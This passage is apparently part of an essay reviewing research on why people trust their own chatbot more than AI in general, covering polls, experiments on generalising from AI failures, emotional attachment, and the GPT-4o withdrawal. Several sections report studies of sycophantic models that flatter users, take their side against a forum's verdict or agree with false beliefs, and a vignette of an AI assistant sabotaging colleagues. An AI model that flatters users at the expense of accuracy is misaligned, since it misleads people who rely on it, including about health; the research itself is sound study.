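By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred AI advice to human advice, but that neither changed their behaviour when they had a real incentive to act one way or another. Equal influence is therefore weak evidence of equal trust, since people may be ignoring both advisers. The result is also a reason for caution about the moral dilemmas, where changing one's mind has no consequences.

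In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said they used AI for research, but only 21% said they could trust its information "most of the time" or "almost always". Another 76% said "sometimes" or "hardly ever". These answers may be consistent, because people can use a source that is only sometimes right if they check what it tells them, although Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction "striking". Someone who trusts AI sometimes may also have judged it quite accurately.

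This contrast is sharpest in medicine. Quinnipiac asked people how they would want a medical scan evaluated, even if AI had been proven more accurate than a doctor. Only 3% would trust AI alone, as Omar did, while 14% wanted only a human and 81% wanted both. Yet 20% of people in the same poll said they sought medical advice from AI, and Pew found the same share using chatbots for it. Many of them may also ask a doctor, which would give them the combination most people want. A pollster would have to ask what they did after reading the answer to find out how many are like Ruth, who went to bed without calling anyone.

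## Why trust in one system and trust in AI in general come apart

Ruth trusts her chatbot more than AI in general, but someone could have the same attitudes without being fond of their chatbot. They might know it from experience and other AI systems mostly from bad news, or they might be answering two different questions.

### What experience teaches

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments about AI* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. One group had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the other had none. Those who talked to the chatbot were less afraid of it and had a more critical and realistic idea of what it could do. But they were no more hopeful than the others about what AI could do for society.

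The contrast between "local" and "global" is slightly too simple, because the conversation also made people less afraid of AI in medicine, though not of AI in more abstract or speculative areas. People may extend their experience to uses they can easily picture.

The experiment measured fear and hope, not trust. Someone who learns that a chatbot is harmless but often wrong may fear it less without trusting it more. One short conversation is also a weak test of the effects of months of use, and with 220 participants, Schmidt and colleagues could easily have missed a small change in hope.

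Longer use of one AI system may affect people's attitudes to other kinds of AI. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* compares survey responses from before and after ChatGPT's release. Undecided people who had tried ChatGPT or often used it were more likely to come to see benefits in healthcare AI, while the public as a whole became a little more cautious about it. This is only a correlation, and people who are curious about new technology may be quicker both to try ChatGPT and to see benefits in medical AI.

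*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI and found that personal experience was the most common reason for both trust and distrust. But people who post in forums about ChatGPT have probably used it. Hardly anyone has personal experience of military drones, and a rejected job applicant may never find out that software read her application.

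Ruth's good experience has understandably had little effect on her view of AI as a whole, because her chatbot's record on swollen calves is poor evidence about software that screens job applicants. To judge other systems like that, she has to rely on what she hears.

### How one AI's failures affect the others

Much of what she hears about AI will be bad, because newspapers don't report ordinary successes, such as a chatbot being right about someone's calf. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites a count of more than 370 incidents involving AI or algorithms that the press reported in three years.

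In a 2010 study of how distrust spreads between machines, Keller and Rice had people do a simulated flight task while monitoring several gauges, each with its own automated aid. Some aids were perfectly reliable and others weren't, but people treated the reliable ones much like the faulty ones. Keller and Rice called this *system-wide trust*, in contrast to trust that people adjust for each component.

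In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described *algorithm aversion*. Longoni and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people have no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they don't know how well either performs. After seeing both make mistakes, they reduce their reliance on the algorithm more than on the human. Everett and colleagues add that trust falls quickly after errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy. These findings concern trust in the algorithm that made the mistake, so they can explain distrust of AI in general only if the mistake also damages the reputation of other systems.

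*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether wrongdoing has this effect. The 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and many of its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and kept working. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do bad things, such as breaking the law after being told not to.

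One chatbot's sabotage raised the average rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. A person's sabotage raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

In another experiment, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues called the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general, even though the name might have encouraged them to treat Ezal as a special case. The rating for all AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, an increase about two-fifths as large as Ezal's own, from 2.38 to 5.17. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans in general barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

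The "double standard" is that participants changed their opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humans. Even after reading about the sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave badly. They already had a fairly low opinion of humanity, so reading about another human saboteur may have changed it little.

These ratings measured moral character, not trust, and the story was odd because office chatbots don't usually look for excuses to fall behind. But people also seem to judge other AI systems by one system's honest mistakes. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies, mostly about government services, with 3,724 people in total. In one, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person,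 doing the same job in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than they see people. In one study, they told some participants that the algorithms used in different states had very little in common because different contractors trained them. Participants who weren't told this rated another algorithm's chance of failure at 5.28 and another person's at 4.39. Among those who were told, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This result also suggests that the gap didn't come from people expecting less of algorithms from the start, which the design left possible because everyone in these studies read about a failure. Learning that the algorithms were different shouldn't have closed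 a gap that came from low expectations.

Knowing more about AI did not seem to stop people from generalising more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. People with a background in computing did so too, and scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference. But when participants read that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's assistance, they expected no more errors than from a person working alone.

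In four further experiments, reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalise more from an AI's errors than from similar human errors. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. This explanation and the one based on similarity could both be true. If people generalise because AI seems rigid, a chatbot that admits a mistake and corrects it should harm other systems' reputations less than a benefits calculator would, but the correction shouldn't help much if they generalise because all AIs seem alike.

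In an experiment with 250 people, Qin, Zhou and Zhong's *Why human mistakes hurt more?* found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the errors were serious or minor. This is compatible with the findings that people react more strongly to AI in other respects, because someone can be angry with a careless clerk without suspecting every other clerk.

This leaves a gap, because if one AI's sabotage counts against all AIs, it should count against Ruth's chatbot too. The most likely explanation is that months of useful conversations outweigh a news story about a different system, as Mayer and colleagues' account of trust between people would suggest. But these experiments don't confirm this for AI, because participants judged systems they had no experience with. A better test would give regular users of one chatbot a report of misconduct by another company's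 AI, then measure how much their trust fell in their own chatbot and in AI as a whole.

### Whether good conduct spreads as far

If good conduct spread as easily as bad, Ruth's experience would gradually raise her trust in AI in general, and her two attitudes would move closer together. The studies by Schmidt and colleagues and Manoli and colleagues don't establish that only bad conduct spreads, because comparing them means comparing a short chat with an act of sabotage. A fair comparison would need an AI that did something as good as the sabotage was bad, such as rescuing its colleagues' project even though this left it worse off. Manoli and colleagues compared bad conduct only with neutral conduct, and they list good conduct as a subject for future research.

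An encounter with a helpful chatbot might improve people's opinion of AI in general, as the reduced fear of medical AI suggests. Manoli and colleagues note that a friendly encounter with one member of an unfamiliar group often improves people's opinion of the whole group, and people do seem to treat AI as a group they don't belong to. When Longoni and colleagues asked participants how much they saw various algorithms and people as part of their own group, the average was 1.86 out of 7 for algorithms and 5.34 for people.

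People can also generalise from a system's success at one task to its ability at others. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, and so read too much into both an AI's failures on tasks people find easy and its successes on tasks people find difficult. If a chatbot solves a hard maths problem, people may therefore put too much trust in its opinion of a swollen calf. These results count against the idea that people learn only from an AI's failures, though they don't show that one system's success increases trust in another.

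People may be partly right to generalise from one AI to others, because different models often make the same mistakes. A blog post, *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, describes a comparison of more than 350 AI models. When models got a question wrong, they agreed on the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the best models agreed on wrong answers the most. So if one chatbot misses the signs of a blood clot, people have some reason to worry about other chatbots, but much less reason to worry about a benefits calculator that works in a completely different way.

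If chatbots are alike enough for one chatbot's mistake to count against another, then one chatbot's correct answers should also count in the other's favour. Similarity alone therefore doesn't justify reacting more strongly to bad conduct than to good conduct.

In moral trust, there is a reason to give bad acts more weight than good ones. Even a thief pays for most of what he takes home, so you learn much more about his honesty from seeing him steal once than from seeing him pay for his groceries. Similarly, an AI that is willing to sabotage its colleagues might do months of ordinary work first. This reasoning works less well for trust in performance, because even very competent systems make some mistakes. People who lose faith in all AI after reading about a deliberate deception may therefore be reasoning better than people who lose it after reading about an arithmetic error.

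### Members of Congress and chatbots

Americans often dislike Congress but approve of their own representative. The political scientist Richard Fenno drew attention to this puzzle in the 1970s. In 1983 the psychologist David Sears proposed a more general *person-positivity bias*, in which people judge something more favourably the more it resembles an individual human being. Much of his evidence came from students' ratings of professors and public opinion about politicians. In both, people tended to rate individuals more highly than the groups they belonged to. He suggested that this happens because an individual seems more like us than a group does.

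A chatbot with a name and a friendly manner is more like an individual person than "AI" is, so this bias could make people trust it more. None of the experiments described above was designed to test this, but the ratings collected by Manoli and colleagues allow a rough check. Participants who read that Ezal had done nothing wrong thought the human Ezal was much less likely to behave badly than humans in general (2.70 versus 4.05), as Sears would expect. The AI Ezal was rated only slightly less likely to behave badly than AIs in general (2.38 versus 2.51). Participants also thought it slightly less likely than other AIs to do good things, such as saving someone at a risk to itself.

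They did think the AI Ezal deserved more moral concern than AIs in general (4.89 against 4.28 out of 7). So a name may lead people to care more about an AI without making them expect it to behave better. But Ezal was only a character in a short story, and someone who had talked to it might have seen it as much more of an individual.

Participants in the study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues talked to a chatbot and trusted it somewhat more than they had trusted AI in general, but this could be because the chatbot had been useful. To isolate the bias, researchers could show everyone the same conversation and tell half that it was with a chatbot called Ezal and the other half that it was typical of what AI systems produce. The quality of the answers could not then explain any difference in trust.

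Fenno had a different explanation for the puzzle about Congress. He thought voters judge Congress by whether it solves the country's problems, but judge their own representative by personal style, political views and service to the district. If so, voters who approve of their representative and disapprove of Congress need not be biased. They may be right about both, since a representative can answer every letter and get a local bridge repaired while Congress fails to pass a budget.

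This fits Ruth's case rather well. She judges her chatbot by whether it helps her, and she may judge AI by its effects on jobs, schools and wars. She also chose her chatbot, and could have switched to another if it had kept giving her bad answers. People tend to stop using systems that fail them, so the ones they still use should suit them better than AI systems as a whole. That alone would lead people to trust the systems they use more than AI in general, even if everyone judged every system fairly.

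### One user and 1.2 billion users

The two questions can have different answers even for the same chatbot. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the chatbot fails seriously in one of every 10 million conversations, for example by persuading someone to ignore a blood clot.

Suppose Ruth has ten conversations a week with a chatbot, and one conversation in 10 million goes seriously wrong. She can expect one serious failure about every 19,000 years. If 1.2 billion people use the chatbot as often as she does, they have 12 billion conversations a week, and 1,200 of these go seriously wrong, which is over 60,000 a year. Ruth can reasonably ignore the risk to herself, even though a health minister can't ignore the total.

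Ruth's experience is also poor evidence about the minister's problem. Suppose the chatbot failed seriously in one conversation out of every thousand, which would mean 12 million serious failures a week. Ruth would still have about a 59% chance of going a whole year without one. She could therefore have a good year with her chatbot and remain just as worried about its effect on society, without ignoring her own experience.

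A low average failure rate can hide large differences between users. If all the serious failures happened in the 1% of conversations that are about health, the rate in those conversations would be one in 100,000. The risk would still be tiny for someone who asks a medical question once a month. But someone with a chronic illness who asked one every day for twenty years would have about a 7% chance of a serious failure, and much less reason than Ruth to ignore the risk.

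Some failures also harm people other than the user. If a chatbot helped a stranger build a weapon, Ruth could be among the victims even if every answer it gave her was excellent. She could trust the chatbot to advise her and still think it a danger to the public.

Ruth can also choose whether to consult her chatbot, but she can't choose whether to deal with many other AI systems. Longoni and colleagues point out that people usually can't decide whether an algorithm or a person will calculate their unemployment benefits. According to research summarised by The Living Library, one cause of algorithm aversion is a desire for agency, or control over one's own decisions. So trust in AI in general may be lower partly because "AI" includes systems that other people use to make decisions about us.

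Self-interest may matter too. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. Ruth benefits from her chatbot every day, which may make her slower to find fault with it than with a system that benefits only her employer.

The scale calculation shows that Ruth's two attitudes can both be reasonable, but not that people hold them because of scale. Pew found that Americans are more worried about AI's effect on society than on themselves, which fits this explanation but also several others. Researchers could learn more by asking people to estimate their own risk and the total number of people harmed, then checking whether those estimates predict their trust. Pessianzadeh and colleagues cite separate questionnaires for attitudes to language models in general and to the model a person mainly uses, so some of the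 tools already exist.

### When people trust AI more for others

Personal use doesn't always increase trust in AI. Everett and colleagues cite a study that found people trusted a self-driving car less for themselves than for others. This doesn't refute the explanations above, because the study compared trust for oneself and for other people, not trust in one system and in AI in general.

One likely reason is that a passenger can't check what the car will do before it does it. Ruth could think about her chatbot's answer before deciding whether to call a doctor. The danger is also more obvious in a car. A wrong answer about a blood clot could also kill Ruth, but reading it in bed doesn't feel like travelling at 70 miles an hour with nobody at the wheel. And someone who has never been in a self-driving car has no good experience to weigh against the reports of accidents.

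If this is right, the usual gap should shrink or reverse for systems that are unfamiliar, obviously dangerous and hard to check. The scale argument can then work in the other direction. Someone might accept a transport minister's good evidence that self-driving cars would prevent thousands of deaths a year and still refuse to ride in one.

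## What emotional attachment does to trust

Suppose Ruth is fond of her chatbot, which none of the explanations so far requires. She tells it about her day and would be upset if the company withdrew it. She then has an *attachment* to it, an emotional bond in which a person turns to a particular AI for closeness or comfort and feels distress at losing it. This bond could lead her to trust the chatbot for reasons that have little to do with how often it is right.

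Estimates of how many people use AI in ways that could create such a bond vary widely. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that 42.8% of an international sample turned to AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked a similar question of a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, as Ruth does, rather than one designed for companionship.

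### How a bond could lead to trust

Ruth might have started by asking for recipes. The chatbot was always available, so she came back most evenings, and after a few weeks she mentioned that she wasn't sleeping and had quarrelled with her sister. The replies made her feel understood, and she has started to look forward to talking to it. The chatbot has a name and remembers her sister's name, so other chatbots no longer seem like substitutes. When her calf swells, she believes what the chatbot tells her partly because of how she feels about it, so her trust is at least partly *affective*.

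People's answers to questionnaires distinguish affective trust from trust in a system's competence. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a trust scale with 1,546 people and tested it on another 1,426 in China and the United States. The two kinds of trust formed separate factors, and users combined them in different ways. But this doesn't show where affective trust comes from.

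Two large trials tested parts of this explanation. Kirk and colleagues built a *steering vector* for an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. This is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, in this case to make it more *relationship-seeking*. At full strength, the vector made the chatbot joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user's life. Subtracting the vector at full strength made the chatbot cold and formal. In the trial, 2,028 adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the model could see their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

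In the other trial, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, the model whose withdrawal later caused so much protest. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare kinds of use but can't show what chatbot use does overall.

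The effect of replies that feel responsive has the best experimental support. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt more understood by relationship-seeking versions of the AI than by relationship-avoiding ones, by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points. The moderately friendly version produced the strongest attachment, while the friendliest one put some people off. At the end, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

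The evidence on repeated contact is weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, but mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The odds that someone said goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the long or short study. Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day became more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so dependence may have led to longer conversations.

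The two trials had different results on confiding in a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics scored 9 points higher on reliance on the AI than those who discussed politics, and 7 points higher on comfort with sharing personal information. The gap in comfort more than doubled over the month. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. But the trials used different comparison groups, and people free to talk about anything may have talked about what mattered most to them. Answering a set question about what one is grateful for also isn't much like telling a friend a secret.

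Participants in the UK trial easily noticed whether the AI remembered them, but memory had almost no effect on attachment, and only made the AI seem slightly more like a friend. Relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised even when they remembered nothing, so a chatbot can make people feel that it knows them just by being friendly. Memory might matter more after a year, and neither trial tested the effect of giving the chatbot a name.

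### From attachment to trust

Neither trial tested whether attachment causes trust. Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, when people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more emotionally dependent on it. Dependence may have made them trust it more, or trust may have made them more willing to depend on it.

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking people whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they acted on its advice or used its information. People with a relationship-seeking AI scored 2.7 points higher than people with a relationship-avoiding one, but did not find their AI significantly more helpful. This suggests that something other than the AI's performance increased their reliance. However, the effect was small, and people may want to discuss a problem because they want company.

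The same result is also evidence against the simple idea that affection clouds people's judgement. Participants liked the relationship-seeking AI more than the relationship-avoiding one but didn't call it more helpful, so they seem to have judged likeability and helpfulness separately.

In surveys, people trust an AI more when they see qualities in it that might create a bond. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used AI for emotional support. Those who found it more humanlike, more personalised and more private trusted it more. The survey measured whether people *felt* that the AI adapted to them, and friendliness can produce that feeling, so the finding on personalisation need not conflict with the weak effect of memory in the trial. The survey also doesn't show whether seeing an AI as humanlike leads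 people to trust it or the other way round.

Older and poorer users turned to AI for emotional support whether or not they trusted it. Their reasons were practical, such as being able to use it at any hour without being judged.

Psychologists also use "attachment" to mean a person's usual way of behaving in close relationships. *Attachment and trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillath et al., 2021) found that people with insecure attachment styles trusted AI less. Making people feel more anxious about their relationships lowered their trust in AI, and making them feel more secure raised it. These findings are compatible with the idea that a bond increases trust, because an anxious person can be slow to trust AI in general and still cling to one chatbot, as some anxious people do with a partner.

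A bond with one AI may also change what people believe about AI in general. After a month, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking version were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined than the others to believe that AI systems really are conscious, although most still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no such effect. This is one of the few results in which long experience with one system changed an attitude to AI in general, though the attitude was belief in AI consciousness rather than trust.

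### Flattery

People can also come to trust an AI more because it agrees with them, even before they have had time to form a bond with it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

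In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI that either supported or criticised them.

Taking the user's side raised trust in the AI's performance by 6% to 8% and moral trust by 6% to 9%, in both the imagined and real disputes. People were also 13% more willing to use the AI again for similar questions. Their willingness to apologise or make amends was 28% lower in one of the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones.

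At least in the imagined disputes, participants gained trust in the AI's competence and integrity for a bad reason, since the reply that flattered them contradicted the forum's verdict. People often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". So someone who asks her chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister may be most confident that it is impartial when it is flattering her.

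The experiments had no neutral AI, so some of the difference in trust may come from people losing trust in an AI that criticised them. Nobody knew who was in the right in the real quarrels, so some of the people who trusted the supportive AI may have been correct to do so.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, writing some in a warm, humanlike style and others in a neutral one. Tone alone made no significant difference to either kind of trust. Participants read only one reply, so this fits the finding that bonds take time. In a first encounter, agreeing with the user seems to matter more than sounding friendly.

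### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to be warm can make it more flattering and less accurate, though a warm AI needn't be a flattering one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on medical knowledge, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

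The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap was 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a sad user says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

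Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, to check that training itself hadn't damaged the models. The cold models were at most 3 points worse than the originals, and some did better. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score dropped. A company relying on such tests might not notice that its friendlier chatbot had become worse at answering worried people.

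If Ruth had told a chatbot like this that she felt low and thought she had pulled a muscle, her message would have resembled those the warm models handled badly. Her fondness for the chatbot would also have been a response to its warmth, which made it less accurate.

But this doesn't show that every warm chatbot is less accurate. Companies may train their models in more sophisticated ways, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. When they simply instructed models to be warm, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. They tested models, not users, so they can't say whether people trusted the warm versions more. The two teams' results suggest that one change in training could make a model less accurate and more trusted, but neither team measured both effects in the same system.

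The effect of attachment on trust matters more as chatbots become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Their trial compared five versions, and the typical 2025 model was closest to the one that produced the strongest attachment.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

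In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, and many users were devastated to lose it. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), which compares comments in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who said they had cried all morning and that the old model had been "like a friend of my heart". Others complained that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

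According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and let paying customers use GPT-4o again. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. About six months later, on 29 January 2026, the company announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

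OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the company had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of them couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. For a chatbot with 500 million daily users, 0.1% is still half a million people.

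*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts by users protesting under the slogan "Keep4o". About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. Almost half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed a bond, while roughly two-thirds of all the posts expressed neither. Some users were angry mainly because the company had taken away their choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

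The protest shows that some people were deeply attached to GPT-4o, but not that attachment was its only cause. It is also weak evidence about typical users, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post.

### What the users were attached to

It isn't obvious what these users had trusted. They might have trusted the *model*, the trained system that produces the answers; its *persona*, the character and manner it shows in conversation; the *product*, ChatGPT, with its memory and settings; or the *company*, OpenAI.

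When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, the model and its persona changed, but the company and the product stayed the same. Someone who trusted OpenAI or ChatGPT should have seen GPT-5 as an upgrade, or at least worth trying. Many of the protesters didn't. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", which suggests that the model's ability wasn't the main attraction either. But because the model and its persona changed together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

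Replika is an app whose users create an AI companion and can customise its appearance and personality. Roughly half of them are in romantic relationships with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). In 2023 the company stopped the companions from taking part in erotic roleplay. Companions that used to join in now said, "let's change the subject". It was still the same company and the same app, but many users reacted as though the companion they knew had gone.

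*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* proposes that users care about *identity continuity*, the feeling that the companion's persona stays the same over time. On this view, keeping the same app isn't enough if the companion behaves like someone else.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts about the Replika change with posts about the switch to GPT-5. The Replika change led to more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion completely. In both cases, users who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back. In another study, Replika users imagined losing various things. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app, car or brand as by losing their companion, but a pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more than the companion.

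If a user is attached to a chatbot's persona, that attachment can outlast the reasons for trusting the system. Suppose a company replaces the model behind Ruth's chatbot but trains the new one to sound exactly like the old one. Ruth might not notice, and she would stay attached. But her months of good answers came from the old model, so they are poor evidence of what the new one knows about blood clots. GPT-4o's users knew that something had changed. A perfect imitation would have spared them the grief, but it would also have given them less reason to ask whether their trust was still justified.

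The reverse can happen too. Developers could still use GPT-4o after February 2026, so another company could have offered it in a different app. Someone who trusted the model's judgement should have been willing to switch to that app, but someone who had grown attached to a companion over a year of conversations might have felt that the same model, without those conversations, was a stranger.

"My chatbot" therefore refers to several things, and which of them Ruth should know about depends on what she is trusting it to do. Whether it is right about her calf depends mostly on the model and the company's instructions to it, but whether her secrets stay private depends on the company, however discreet the persona seems. A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI altered GPT-4o several times, and in 2025 it reversed one update because the model had become too sycophantic.

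Users at least sometimes distinguish the model from the company. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the Keep4o movement by theme. About 15% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users trusted the company. These percentages measure what users discussed, not how much they trusted the model or the company, but they are consistent with CIP's finding that people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them.

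### Whether attachment misleads

The case against trust based on attachment is that people become attached to an AI for reasons unrelated to its reliability. A friendly manner made people more attached without making the AI more helpful to them. People trusted an AI more when it agreed with them, even when it was probably giving them bad advice, and training models to be warm made them less accurate. If these results hold for the chatbots people use, attachment doesn't show that an AI is reliable, and people may sometimes be more attached to less reliable ones. Companies also have a reason to encourage attachment, since attached users come back.

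People rarely decide to trust their friends by examining evidence. They meet often, confide in each other and grow fond of each other, and at some point they realise that they trust each other. Everett and colleagues mention research that calls such affective trust "more irrational" than trust based on evidence. But if trust normally forms this way, it would be odd to call it a mistake just because one party is a machine.

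The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh defended a relational account of this kind in *Can we trust robots?* (2012). He contrasted it with the view that separate individuals assess each other and then decide whether to trust. In his account, trust is usually already part of the relationships in which people live, and they question whether it is justified only when something disturbs it. A robot that people experience as something like another person can become part of such a relationship, even though it is neither a human being nor a mere tool. On this view, Ruth didn't skip a step when she went to bed without first assessing her chatbot's accuracy, because trusting it had become part of how she lived with it.

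Ruth's fondness may also partly reflect how useful the chatbot has been. A feeling can sum up experience she can no longer describe in detail, just as an experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say why. If so, the contrast between trusting from evidence and from feeling is too sharp.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some support for both views. For 45% of participants, liking for the AI and sadness at leaving it rose together, as one would expect in a relationship that was going well. But 23% became sadder to leave an AI that they liked less and less, and relationship-seeking versions made this pattern more common. About one additional person showed it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. On average, participants also felt less understood over the weeks, while their attachment grew.

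The relational account seems right about how trust forms, and right that people needn't calculate anything first, but this doesn't show that the resulting trust is deserved. A sister's affection is some evidence that she will be careful, as goodwill accounts of trust emphasise, but a chatbot's warmth is much weaker evidence, because its developers can make the chatbot warmer for every user at once without making it more careful.

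Coeckelbergh's account can allow for this, since he suggests adjusting both how robots appear and what people expect of them, so that people can trust them appropriately. For a chatbot, that might mean sounding less certain about medical questions than about recipes, even if that made it less charming. It would also help if users gave more weight to the times the chatbot was tested. One evening when it told Ruth she had been unfair to her sister is better evidence of its honesty than many evenings when it comforted her.

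### Whether attached users notice a decline

Attachment would be less worrying if attached users noticed when their chatbot became less reliable. None of the trials above tested whether they do. Kirk and colleagues kept each participant on the same version for the whole month, and Ibrahim and colleagues had no users in their study.

GPT-4o's users noticed a change, and some of them complained about reasoning as well as tone. But the change was hard to miss, because OpenAI announced the new model and its manner was different. Many users said that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have noticed a real difference but misidentified it.

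Users are least likely to notice a change that makes a chatbot less accurate and more pleasant. People who talked with flattering models called them "objective", which shows how hard such a change can be to detect from inside a conversation. These people had no bond with the AI, so the mistake doesn't require attachment, though attachment might make people slower to correct it. On the other hand, someone who talks to a chatbot every day knows its habits well and might notice an uncharacteristic answer sooner than an occasional user would.

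Researchers could test which effect is stronger by recruiting regular users with different degrees of attachment to their chatbot. For some users, the chatbot would start making more mistakes on harmless questions but keep its usual manner. For others, it would stay as accurate but become colder. If attached users kept following the inaccurate chatbot's advice but abandoned the cold one, their trust would depend on the chatbot's manner rather than its reliability.

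## What would justify trusting a particular AI

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the system became more or less trustworthy. Trust that would stay the same regardless is *unwarranted*, even if the system is excellent. Secretly making a chatbot worse and seeing whether attached users notice would test whether their trust is warranted.

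### Stating the contract

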